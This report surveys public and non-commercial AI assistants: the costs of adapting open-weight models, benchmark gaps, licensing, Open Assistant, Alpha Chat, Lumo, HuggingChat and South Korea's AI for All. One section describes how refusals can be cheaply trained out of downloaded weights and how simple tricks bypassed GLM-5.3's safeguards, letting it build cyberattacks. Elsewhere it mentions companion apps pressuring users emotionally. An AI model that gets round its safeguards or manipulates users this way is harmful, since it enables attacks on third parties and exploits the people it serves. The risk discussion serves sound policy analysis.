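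The Qwen version shows how much this saves. Alibaba had trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and AI Singapore continued training the 32-billion-parameter model on a little over 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, a 360th of what Alibaba had used. If the chips ran at 30 percent of their theoretical speed and cost $2 an hour each, AI Singapore's training would have cost about $36,000 and Alibaba's about $13 million. Collecting the text, testing the results and paying the staff surely cost AI Singapore much more than the chips.

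When it was released, the adapted model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on AI Singapore's own tests of the region's languages. The team could also change suppliers without starting over, because it kept its text collections, tests and experienced staff. Each change still took time, and the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 versions of SEA-LION appeared roughly half a year after the models they were based on.

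Other organizations have built on SEA-LION, including the Indonesian technology company GoTo, which used it for its Sahabat-AI models. AI Singapore offers a demonstration site and access for programmers but hasn't tried to win a mass audience. SEA-LION therefore offers little evidence about whether the public would choose an adapted model over ChatGPT, though it does show that adapting one is affordable.

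### How far behind the downloadable models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the capability gap between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines many tests into one score. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that ruled out Chinese models would therefore be about three months further behind.

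These gaps grow by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. For an operator that adapts a model and then keeps it for a while, the average gap is:

average gap = gap at release + time spent adapting + half the time in service

If a model is two months behind at release, adapting it takes six months, as it did for SEA-LION, and the operator replaces it once a year, the average gap is 14 months. If the operator skips the adaptation and replaces the model every four months, the average gap is four months. The general ability lost by heavily adapting a model for local needs can therefore outweigh the benefit, unless the base model is poor at the language in question.

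Other estimates of the gap differ somewhat. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October 2026. The best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on an index built from about fifteen tests. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so the cybersecurity estimate is rough.

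Over a longer period the gap has clearly narrowed. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four tests into one score. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o in a similar comparison.

### What these measures miss

Public test scores can overstate a model's ability because developers know which tests outsiders will use, and questions from those tests leak into training data. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about two months behind the best American ones on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own selection, which included non-public tests.

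| Test (percent solved) | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly not | 46 | 63 | 79 |

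CAISI combined its tests with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

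CAISI has a stake in the results because its job includes comparing Chinese models with American ones, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. American companies also tune their models to tests. In April 2025 Meta advertised that a special chatty version of its Llama 4 ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The downloadable version later ranked about thirtieth.

Models differ more on long tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested how well models could attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, got to step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the top two finished six and seven attempts in ten.

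Small differences in reliability add up over so many steps. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that finished one attempt in ten would succeed at 93.1 percent of steps, and one that finished seven in ten would succeed at 98.9 percent, so the two would look close on a test of single steps. This simplifies, because real agents can retry, but it helps explain why open-weight models can do well on short tests and disappoint as agents. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart.

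Companies also have models that the public can't use. Anthropic, for example, at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected security teams. The most capable models are therefore further ahead than any comparison of public models shows. This matters little to someone choosing an assistant today, but it suggests how soon the standard may rise.

### Good enough for what people ask

The case for a public assistant based on open weights is that most people don't need the best model. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by economists working with OpenAI, examined about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts. Practical advice, information searches and writing made up nearly 80 percent of use. About two thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate or criticize text the user supplied. Only about 4 percent of messages concerned programming. Today's open-weight models are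 far stronger than the models that answered those messages in 2024 and 2025, so they could handle nearly all such requests.

However, counting messages may understate the importance of difficult work. Someone with 50 easy questions and one difficult job a month may choose an assistant for the difficult job, then use it for everything else. The study also predates the widespread use of agents. Even then, people used Claude differently. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that programming and mathematical work made up more than a third of Claude's usage.

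Interconnects argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up". Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground mainly in repetitive automation, where a business wants one fixed task done cheaply. A general assistant does almost the opposite kind of work, because its users keep asking for new things.

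People who don't pay rarely get the best closed models. Free Gemini users, for instance, have only Flash-Lite. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site iFeng, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index at its launch. A nonprofit that offered it for free would almost certainly have a stronger model than Google's free plan. So for ordinary questions, the model need not be the weak point of a non-commercial assistant.

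The bill would be larger, though, because DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, about eight times its price for V3.2. In the earlier example of ten million people getting five short answers a day, the answers would cost $32 million a year instead of $3.8 million. With 5,000 input tokens per answer at $1.74 per million, the input would add $159 million a year before discounts for repeated text. An operator could lower the bill by sending easy questions to a small model, as many companies do.

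### Machines for a trillion parameters

An operator that wants to keep conversations on its own machines has to fit the whole model into the memory of its chips. The weights alone need:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often train models with 16 bits per weight and then round the weights to 4 bits, which usually lowers quality a little. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

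| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Smallest common hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | One consumer graphics card (24 GB) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | about 60 GB | One H100 chip (80 GB) |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | Eight H100 chips (640 GB) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 1.5 TB | Eight B300 chips (2.3 TB) |

Eight B300s cost about $480,000 at the $60,000 each assumed earlier. A national service with millions of users would need many such servers anyway, so this minimum hardly matters. A school district or a small charity can't afford it, so it can use the strongest models only by renting access and sending its conversations to someone else's data center. It can still run a smaller model that is perhaps a year behind.

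### Why companies publish weights

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter comparing AI models to Linux, the operating system that Linus Torvalds started in 1991. At the time, computer companies sold their own closed versions of Unix, an older system. Linux was weaker at first, but it was free and anyone could change it. Programmers from many companies improved it until it overtook the closed versions, and it now runs most web servers and is the core of Android. Zuckerberg expected Meta's Llama models to develop in the same way and to lead the industry from 2025.

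According to the letter, Meta could give models away because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta earns its money from advertising, and it benefits if competitors can't charge much for AI and if outside programmers build tools that work with Llama.

Meta's plans changed within a year. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and in July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, the model Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service.

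By then Chinese companies were publishing most of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot and Z.ai were little known abroad, and free weights brought them attention, researchers and customers who would never send data to a server in China. Both companies also sell access to versions they host themselves. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service in late October 2026 and published the weights about 12 days later, which gave it a short head start over other hosts. Alibaba and Amazon have another reason to publish weights, because they rent out the computers on which people run such models. Still, Alibaba has not published the weights of some of its stronger models, including Qwen 3.6 Plus.

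All of these reasons for publishing models could disappear. A company that trails the leaders gives up little revenue by publishing its model, but it has more to lose once customers would pay for the model. Rising costs also discourage publishing. Meta stopped publishing its main model while it still trailed the leaders and was spending heavily on data centers and researchers.

Linux is safer to depend on than an open-weight model because thousands of programmers each contribute small changes, and its license requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the modified code. If one company leaves, the others still have everything they need to produce the next version. An open-weight model comes from one company's training run. People who adapt it can't merge their improvements into the next model, and if the company stops, they have neither its training data nor its computers.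 Fully open models such as Olmo are closer to Linux, since outsiders can repeat the training if they have enough computing power. The software around the models also resembles Linux. PyTorch, which most developers use for training, began at Meta and has belonged to a foundation under the Linux Foundation since 2022.

### Licenses and politics

Some licenses put public users at a disadvantage. Llama 4's terms don't allow companies or individuals based in the European Union to use the model directly, though they may use products that others build with it. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must also ask Meta for permission. Moonshot asked large businesses that use Kimi K2 to display the model's name. OpenAI's gpt-oss, most Qwen models and DeepSeek R1 have standard licenses with very few conditions. If a developer changes the license for its next model,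 those permissions still apply to the old one.

Chinese models also reflect Chinese rules. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's models have refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and have repeated the government's position on Taiwan. CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did.

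Operators can train a model to stop avoiding some topics. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1. Experts had identified about 300 topics that DeepSeek's model avoided, and Perplexity trained it on about 40,000 questions on those topics, with factual answers. Perplexity reported that the model then answered freely and reasoned as well as before. But in March an independent developer found that R1 1776 still refused many requests written in Chinese.

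Slant may also appear in unexpected places, such as computer code. The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek R1 was more likely to write insecure code if the request mentioned a subject such as Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't conclude that DeepSeek intended this, and it may be a side effect of political training. American models have their own biases, and their developers don't disclose their training data either. But a ministry that gave schoolchildren a Chinese model would have to defend that choice in public, and it couldn't inspect the training data to show that the model was sound.

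### If the releases stop

If companies stopped publishing models tomorrow, a public assistant could keep using the weights it had already downloaded. It would work as well as it does today, and its search tool would still find recent news. But it would fall further behind commercial assistants every month, and people who use agents would notice first.

According to 佘, Chinese companies released no flagship model for more than two months after Kimi K3 in July 2026, only lighter ones. American companies had recently strengthened their defenses against distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers, and some observers concluded that Chinese companies couldn't advance without copying. 佘 considers K3.1 Pro the clearest counterexample, and Moonshot says K3's progress came from its own designs. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, the stage where another model's answers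 are most useful, so its release doesn't show whether Chinese companies can advance without distillation. If open models do rely on it, closed companies could slow their progress even if Chinese companies remained willing to give models away.

Operators have several alternative suppliers, so the supply of open models is unlikely to stop completely. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviews releases from early 2026, including a 400-billion-parameter model from the American start-up Arcee AI and models from India's Sarvam and Canada's Cohere. But few of these suppliers are close to the frontier. Governments could also treat projects like Apertus as insurance. An adapted Kimi would serve the public better today, but a country that only adapts foreign models will have few people who can train a model if it ever needs its own.

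### Weights that nobody can recall

The strongest objection to open weights is that companies can't stop criminals from using them. A company that sells access to a closed model can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this to copies of weights it has published. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023 researchers removed most of the refusals from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

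The danger has grown with the models' abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple tricks got around its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests but never worked on the protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, but government testers at UK AISI and CAISI saw the same weakness in Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

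Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a more specific risk. When Mozilla fixes a security hole in Firefox, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to identify the holes and build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The victim only had to click once to open a web page.

Nathan Lambert, formerly of Ai2, argued in early autumn 2026 that even publishing Mythos would have caused "an acceleration" of existing trouble, not a catastrophe, since GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little visible harm. In October, software makers disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it and regrets the word "fine". He points out that finding a vulnerability is only one step of an attack and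 that open models also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues also accept that defenders benefit.

The gap between open and closed models provides some protection, because defenders can use closed models to find and fix security holes before criminals have anything as good. Anthropic says that its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. That protection shrinks as open models catch up. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for recent models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The protection also depends on people installing updates, which hospitals and small businesses often do late.

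A public assistant that runs an already published model adds very little to this danger, because criminals can download the same weights and the operator can filter what its own users ask. But if a serious attack led governments to restrict the release of strong models, operators would lose their source of new ones. These operators therefore have an interest in how safely companies release their models, but almost no influence over it.

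## Assistants assembled by volunteers and foundations

An operator that downloads a company's model still has to build the rest of the assistant and keep it running. Volunteers tried this in 2023 with Open Assistant. Current AI, a partnership funded by governments and foundations, began trying in 2026 with a chatbot called Alpha Chat. Proton's Lumo and Hugging Face's HuggingChat have similar aims but are run by companies.

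### Open Assistant

LAION, a German nonprofit known for its free collections of captioned images, started Open Assistant within about two months of ChatGPT's release. Free pretrained models already existed, but the conversations that companies used for post-training were mostly secret, so the project asked volunteers to write new ones.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how the website divided the work into small tasks. A volunteer could write an opening question, answer another volunteer's question as the assistant, add a follow-up, label a message for quality, or rank several answers to the same question. Nobody had to finish a whole conversation, so little was lost if a volunteer left after ten minutes. Wikipedia had benefited from dividing work in the same way.

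Volunteers often disagreed about which answer was best, so the software combined their rankings using a voting method called ranked pairs. It counted how many people preferred each answer to each of the others. It then accepted the preferences with the most votes first and skipped any that would create a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

By April 2023 more than 13,500 volunteers had contributed, and the collection held 161,443 messages in 35 languages with 461,292 quality ratings. Writing opening questions was very popular, but about 52,000 of the 66,497 conversations were a single unanswered question. Answering took more effort and often some research, although many volunteers found it the most enjoyable task. The website gave extra points for answers and used a lottery to decide which new questions went forward.

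The volunteers were also unrepresentative of the public. A small number wrote much of the text, mostly in English and Spanish. Of the 226 who answered a survey on the project's chat server, 201 were men. Models trained on the collection therefore learned mainly what young men interested in AI consider a good answer. Some volunteers pasted in text from ChatGPT, and moderators banned those they caught. The developers also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but they acknowledge some copied text probably remained.

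To test the data, the developers used it to train Pythia, a free model with 12 billion parameters. They then asked people to choose between its answers and those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT's free version at the time. Without ties, people preferred Open Assistant's answer in 48.3 percent of 5,889 comparisons. The paper gives a margin of error of 1.28 percentage points, which follows from the standard formula:

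margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 5,889)

That formula assumes 5,889 independent judgments, but the judgments came from only 348 submissions of about 20 comparisons each. The results also varied widely from question to question, so a different set of questions could have changed the total by much more than the margin suggests. The developers recruited judges on the project's own chat server and on social media, where supporters were probably overrepresented.

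A pleasant answer can also be wrong. In one example from Kilcher and colleagues' paper, a user asks why a short program for calculating factorials fails. Open Assistant attributes the failure to the indentation, while GPT-3.5 explains that the program never stops if it starts with an even number. A later version of the paper dropped the preference result from its abstract and reported improvements on standard tests instead. The experiment is decent evidence that volunteers can teach a model to converse, but it only weakly supports the claim that they had nearly matched ChatGPT.

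Kilcher's *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!* (2023) announced the OpenAssistant chatbot that April. Its largest model was built on Meta's LLaMA, whose license ruled out commercial use. Companies also supplied the computing power, with Redmond AI providing it for training and Stability AI and Hugging Face for answering users.

Open Assistant closed in October 2023. According to Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed*, its founder, Yannic Kilcher, declared the project a success because other teams were using its data, but admitted that running the infrastructure and moderating contributions took more work than the project could justify. The chatbot soon went offline. According to DINAcon HACKnight's *Open Assistant*, when organizers of a Swiss programming event wanted an AI to suggest exercises based on Open Assistant, they had to use HuggingChat, which was running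 Meta's Llama 2.

Open Assistant's data lasted longer, and anyone can still download the final edition, oasst2. It has about 14,000 finished conversations, up from about 11,000 in April 2023, so most of the work dates from the first few months. Researchers at the University of Washington used fewer than 10,000 examples from the first edition to train Guanaco, one of the best open chat models of mid-2023. Ai2 later used about 7,000 to train Tülu 3, less than one percent of that model's example answers.

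The volunteers' work therefore ended up mostly in models that other people built. Wikipedia editors can see their corrections appear in the articles people read, but those who wrote answers for Open Assistant in 2023 can no longer use the service. This may make it harder to keep volunteers for years.

### Current AI's money

Current AI has much more money than Open Assistant had. It began at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI. By July 2026, funders had committed more than $400 million, about 16 percent of the target, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. The French government contributed €100 million. Other funders include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Salesforce and Google DeepMind.

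Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, previously ran Mozilla's AI strategy. She told reporters that the backers are "not investors, they're funders", so Current AI doesn't face the pressure for financial returns that changed OpenAI. It still has ties to commercial AI companies. Google, which runs Gemini, provides some of its money, although this would be a more serious problem if Current AI depended on Google as heavily as Mozilla does. In its launch announcement, Current AI (2025) also named supporters such as the heads of Hugging Face and Mistral, along with Fidji Simo, then head of Instacart, who joined OpenAI later that year to run its products.

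The money has to cover many projects. In June 2026 Current AI awarded its first grants, $3.2 million in all, to four organizations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. They are building datasets for more than 50 African languages, tools that keep Indigenous communities' data on their own territory, and ways to audit AI systems. Current AI also worked with the Indian government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Answers cost the provider nothing because the device does the computation itself, but a device that small can only run a small model.

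Asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir answered, "Scale is not always the measure." This is a reasonable way to judge a dataset for a language with few speakers. It fits less well with her other stated aim, an AI that is free to everyone like the World Wide Web, because that would need to reach a great many people.

### AI Potluck and Alpha Chat

Current AI's attempt at a general assistant is called AI Potluck. AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public* describes the goal as an easy-to-use product made entirely of open-source components. The project's partners gave themselves twelve months, and launched their first milestone, Alpha Chat, in Geneva in July 2026 after seven weeks of work.

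Ten organizations contributed, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab. Each brought something it already had, such as a model, safety software or computing power, so the assistant could be built in seven weeks. Wikipedia's founders also saved time by using existing wiki software. But an assistant assembled this way may be harder to maintain than to build. If an answer is wrong because the search tool returned the wrong page and the model relied on it, two organizations may each think the other should fix it.

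Current AI chose Apertus as the foundation model for its new chatbot after an independent comparison of open-weight models, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. The criteria were the origin of the training data, openness, governance and ability in many languages. Apertus is a natural winner by these criteria, but only the last concerns what the model can do, and none covers reasoning, programming or reliable use of tools.

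Using Apertus probably makes Alpha Chat's answers much worse. The chatbot came out shortly before Apertus 1.5, so it presumably started with the original model, which some users had called unusable. Companies such as Moonshot have published stronger models that would have given better answers, but they keep the training data secret. Apertus makes sense for Current AI, which is trying to show that people can build a complete assistant from open parts, but someone who wants help with a tax form has little reason to care whether the parts are open.

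Current AI still calls Alpha Chat experimental. AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* later introduced version 0.2 with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules." The version number and slogan suggest the project is still working on the basics of language support and user control. EPFL stresses that it supplied only the model and does not operate the chatbot or handle users' data.

### Designing without a reason to keep people talking

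Alpha Chat is most distinctive in how it treats its users. It shows them how much time and energy they have used, lists the tools it uses during a conversation, and lets them delete all their data with one click. It doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to stay as long as possible.

Companies have reasons both to prolong conversations and to keep them short. An ad-funded assistant earns more if people see more ads, and a subscription is easier to sell to someone who uses the product every day. But answering costs money, so a company loses by prolonging a conversation with a subscriber who has already paid. The clearest abuses come from companion apps. In 2025 researchers at Harvard Business School found that several popular ones answered more than a third of goodbyes with emotional pressure, for example by making users feel guilty for leaving. Such replies kept people chatting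 longer.

Whether Alpha Chat's design is better for people is uncertain. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people and found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Many people like an assistant with a personality. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for subscribers within days. Alpha Chat leaves out the personality that part of the public wants, which may be good for them but won't help it grow.

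The energy display is more informative for tasks that use a lot of energy. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical ChatGPT answer took about 0.3 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for less than two minutes. Few people would change their habits over that. But if energy use rises in proportion to tokens, an agent task with a hundred times as many tokens would use enough to run the bulb for three hours, and a user might reasonably want to know that.

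Commercial assistants already offer some of the same controls. ChatGPT users can delete all their conversations, and several assistants list the web pages they use. In 2025, however, an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, and the order stayed in force for months. A nonprofit would have to obey such an order too, unless it had never stored the conversations.

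Companies would find it harder to copy the openness of the whole system. Outsiders can inspect Alpha Chat's software and Apertus's training data, and another organization could run its own copy if Current AI changed the rules. Most people will never do either, but they may benefit because others can.

### Lumo's encrypted conversations

Proton, the Swiss company behind Proton Mail, launched its AI assistant Lumo in July 2025 for people who don't want an AI company to keep their conversations. Since 2024 Proton's main shareholder has been the Proton Foundation, a Geneva nonprofit whose role is mainly to prevent a takeover by someone who would abandon the company's commitment to privacy. Proton is still a business funded by subscriptions, so Lumo is only partly non-commercial.

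This resembles the OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI, but Proton has never had to raise billions from investors. Proton doesn't train large models. At launch, Lumo used several open-weight or fully open models, including Mistral's Nemo and Small 3 and Ai2's Olmo 2, and chose among them depending on the question. The public could therefore use Ai2's work through an assistant that Ai2 didn't have to run.

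Proton stores saved conversations with what it calls zero-access encryption. The user's device holds the key, so Proton's staff can't read the history and a thief who copied the database would get only scrambled text. The device also encrypts each new question before sending it, but Proton's server has to decrypt the question for the model to generate an answer, which the server then sends back encrypted. The text is readable in the server's memory while the model runs, so users have to trust Proton's promise to keep no logs and not to train on their chats.

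That still protects users better than an ordinary chatbot does, because there is much less stored text to leak, sell or hand over to a court. It also means Proton lacks the records that other operators use to find mistakes, so it relies on feedback that users volunteer, some of which it has agreed to share with the Apertus team.

### HuggingChat

Hugging Face opened HuggingChat in April 2023 with a model from Open Assistant. It soon switched to stronger models, including Llama 2, as companies published them. The switch was easy because Hugging Face had built the chat software so that operators can replace the model behind it. Hugging Face also published the software, which other groups can use for their own assistants.

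Hugging Face closed HuggingChat in July 2025 and reopened it that October as HuggingChat Omni, which offered more than 100 open models. A small model routes each message to one of them, so an easy question can go to a cheap model and a programming problem to a better one.

The closure shows the risk of relying on a free service that isn't its owner's main business. Users could export their conversations, but they had to go elsewhere for three months. But the models and the software remained available, so anyone with enough money for chips could have opened a replacement.

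Outside companies do the computing for Omni, and Hugging Face gives each user a monthly credit to pay for it. In late 2025 the credit was 10 cents for free accounts and $2 for subscribers, who paid $9 a month. At DeepSeek V3.2's prices and with 5,000 input tokens per answer, 10 cents buys about 60 short answers, or two a day. A free user can try the service with that, but someone who uses an assistant at work would need more.

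### Who uses them

| Service | Operator | Models | Who pays | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant (closed in 2023) | LAION and volunteers | Pythia and LLaMA, trained on volunteers' data | Companies donated computing | 13,500 contributors, chatbot users unknown |
| Public AI Inference Utility | Nonprofit | Apertus, SEA-LION | Partners donate computing | 15,000 users in the first week |
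| Alpha Chat | Current AI and partners | Apertus | Governments, foundations and companies | Unknown |
| Lumo | Proton | Several open models | Proton's subscribers | Unknown |
| HuggingChat | Hugging Face | More than 100 open models | Hugging Face and its subscribers | Unknown |

There are no current counts of active users for any service in the table. Public AI counted its 15,000 users during a week of worldwide news coverage in September 2025, and many of them may have tried Apertus once and left. Neither EPFL nor The Next Web gives any figure for Alpha Chat. There are also no independent tests of Alpha Chat, so its quality has to be estimated from what is known about Apertus.

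Proton says more than 100 million people have signed up for its services, but most came for email or its VPN, and the total doesn't show how many use Lumo. On AlternativeTo's *Apertus Alternatives* page, where visitors recommend software, Lumo has 121 likes and ChatGPT has 460. Lumo does well there for a much younger product, but the site's visitors are already looking for something different.

Many people choose Proton Mail for its privacy. They lose little by doing so, because their email arrives as reliably as it would through Gmail, whereas users of a weaker assistant have to find and correct its mistakes. People who say they care about privacy also often give it up for small rewards. In an experiment at MIT, economists offered some students free pizza if they revealed their friends' email addresses, and students who had said they valued privacy were about as willing as the others. A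 conversation about an illness or a divorce is more sensitive than an email address, so some users may be stricter about privacy with an assistant, at least for certain questions.

People can also use two assistants. Someone might ask Lumo about a medical result and ChatGPT about a spreadsheet, so Lumo can be useful even to people who keep using ChatGPT. The operators' choices suggest that quality matters to most users. HuggingChat replaced its volunteer-trained model when better ones appeared, and Lumo uses models from companies alongside those from nonprofits. Only Alpha Chat uses a considerably weaker model so that it can stay fully open.

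### Subscriptions, donations and grants

Lumo's paid plan cost $12.99 a month at launch, or about $156 a year. In the earlier example of ten million people who each get five short answers a day, the answers and the text the model reads together cost about $30 million a year at DeepSeek V3.2's prices, or $3 per user. One subscriber could pay for the computing of about 50 people, so the operator would need only 2 percent of its users to subscribe to cover this cost. By OpenAI's figures from December 2026, ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers among about 1.2 billion weekly users, or about 8 percent.

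A stronger model would require many more subscribers. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices, the same use costs about $19 per person before discounts for repeated text, so one user in eight would have to subscribe. That is a higher share than ChatGPT's, even though ChatGPT has better models and far more features to sell. Subscribers also ask more of the service than free users do, and staff costs are extra. Subscriptions can therefore support a modest chat service with a generous free plan, but an assistant nearly as good as the best open-weight models would probably need strict limits on free use, which would make it less of a public service.

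Donations would cover less. The Wikimedia Foundation receives $168 million a year in contributions, or about 11 cents for each device that visits Wikipedia in a month. An assistant that costs $3 per user would need roughly 27 times as much for each one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people who use an assistant daily have more reason to give than people who occasionally open an encyclopedia article, but donors would still have to be much more generous than Wikipedia's.

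The messaging app Signal is a closer precedent because it is a free nonprofit service with high running costs. In 2023 it expected to need about $50 million a year by 2025. It has many small donors, but it could grow before it had them because WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton had lent it more than $100 million, and few public assistants will find a backer like that.

Current AI has found several. Its $400 million in commitments would pay for the chat service, at $30 million a year, for 13 years if it spent the money on nothing else. Current AI can therefore afford to serve many people, but not to train a frontier model. Even the full $2.5 billion, spread evenly over five years, is $500 million a year, a little over half the annual cost of the example agent service.

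Grants also end, and funders tend to prefer funding new projects to paying another year of server bills. Open Assistant closed because of such routine costs. If Alpha Chat attracts many users before Current AI's five years are over, someone else will have to pay its bills.

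## South Korea's free assistant for every resident

South Korea is making the largest attempt to pay for AI assistants out of taxes. It plans to launch AI for All, a set of free assistants for its roughly 51 million residents, on December 15, 2026. The program's 2027 budget is 250 billion won (about $167 million), about 40 percent of the total that Current AI's funders have committed so far.

The government wants to reduce reliance on foreign AI services and narrow the digital divide, according to an article on its official website, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026). Koh notes that foreign companies strictly limit free use and can raise prices or end a service whenever they like. On December 2, the science ministry confirmed the launch date and said that three separate services would appear under the shared brand (김, 2026, *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는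 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*).

### What the companies have to provide

The ministry opened bidding in July and chose three consortia from six applicants on August 28, according to Nam (2026) in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*. SK Telecom and KT, the country's two largest phone companies, each lead one, and Kakao, which runs the messaging app KakaoTalk, leads the third.

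Each consortium must offer a general chatbot and an agent for public services. The agent should eventually find benefits a person qualifies for, check the conditions and submit the application. Officials said at a briefing that the essential functions of both must be free and have no usage limits (안, 2026, *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스*). Companies may charge for specialized or more advanced functions, or carry ads in them.

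The ministry also decides which models the companies can use. At least 50 percent of the service must run on Korean models that meet the government's standard for independent development, and at least 30 percent on Korean models from other companies. Foreign models can make up at most 20 percent, and only for work that Korean models can't easily do, such as difficult reasoning (서, 2026, *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*).

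In July the ministry was considering measuring these shares by output tokens, which would make the foreign quota smaller than it looks. Suppose nine in ten requests need 500 tokens each, and the tenth is a hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The hard problems would then account for 69 percent of all tokens, so an operator that used its whole 20 percent foreign quota on them could send only about 29 percent of them to a foreign model.

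An operator without these quotas could build on the best open-weight model available, as AI Singapore does. The Korean services must use Korean models for most of their work, even if a stronger Chinese model is free to download. In return, Korean developers get a guaranteed customer, and the country keeps people who know how to train large models.

### A public service run by private companies

AI for All has a public purpose, but companies run its services, train most of the models and keep users' data. The state pays for much of the computing, sets the terms and can drop an operator. An official told the July briefing that user numbers would probably decide which services succeed, and that the ministry might replace an operator with very few users after an annual review.

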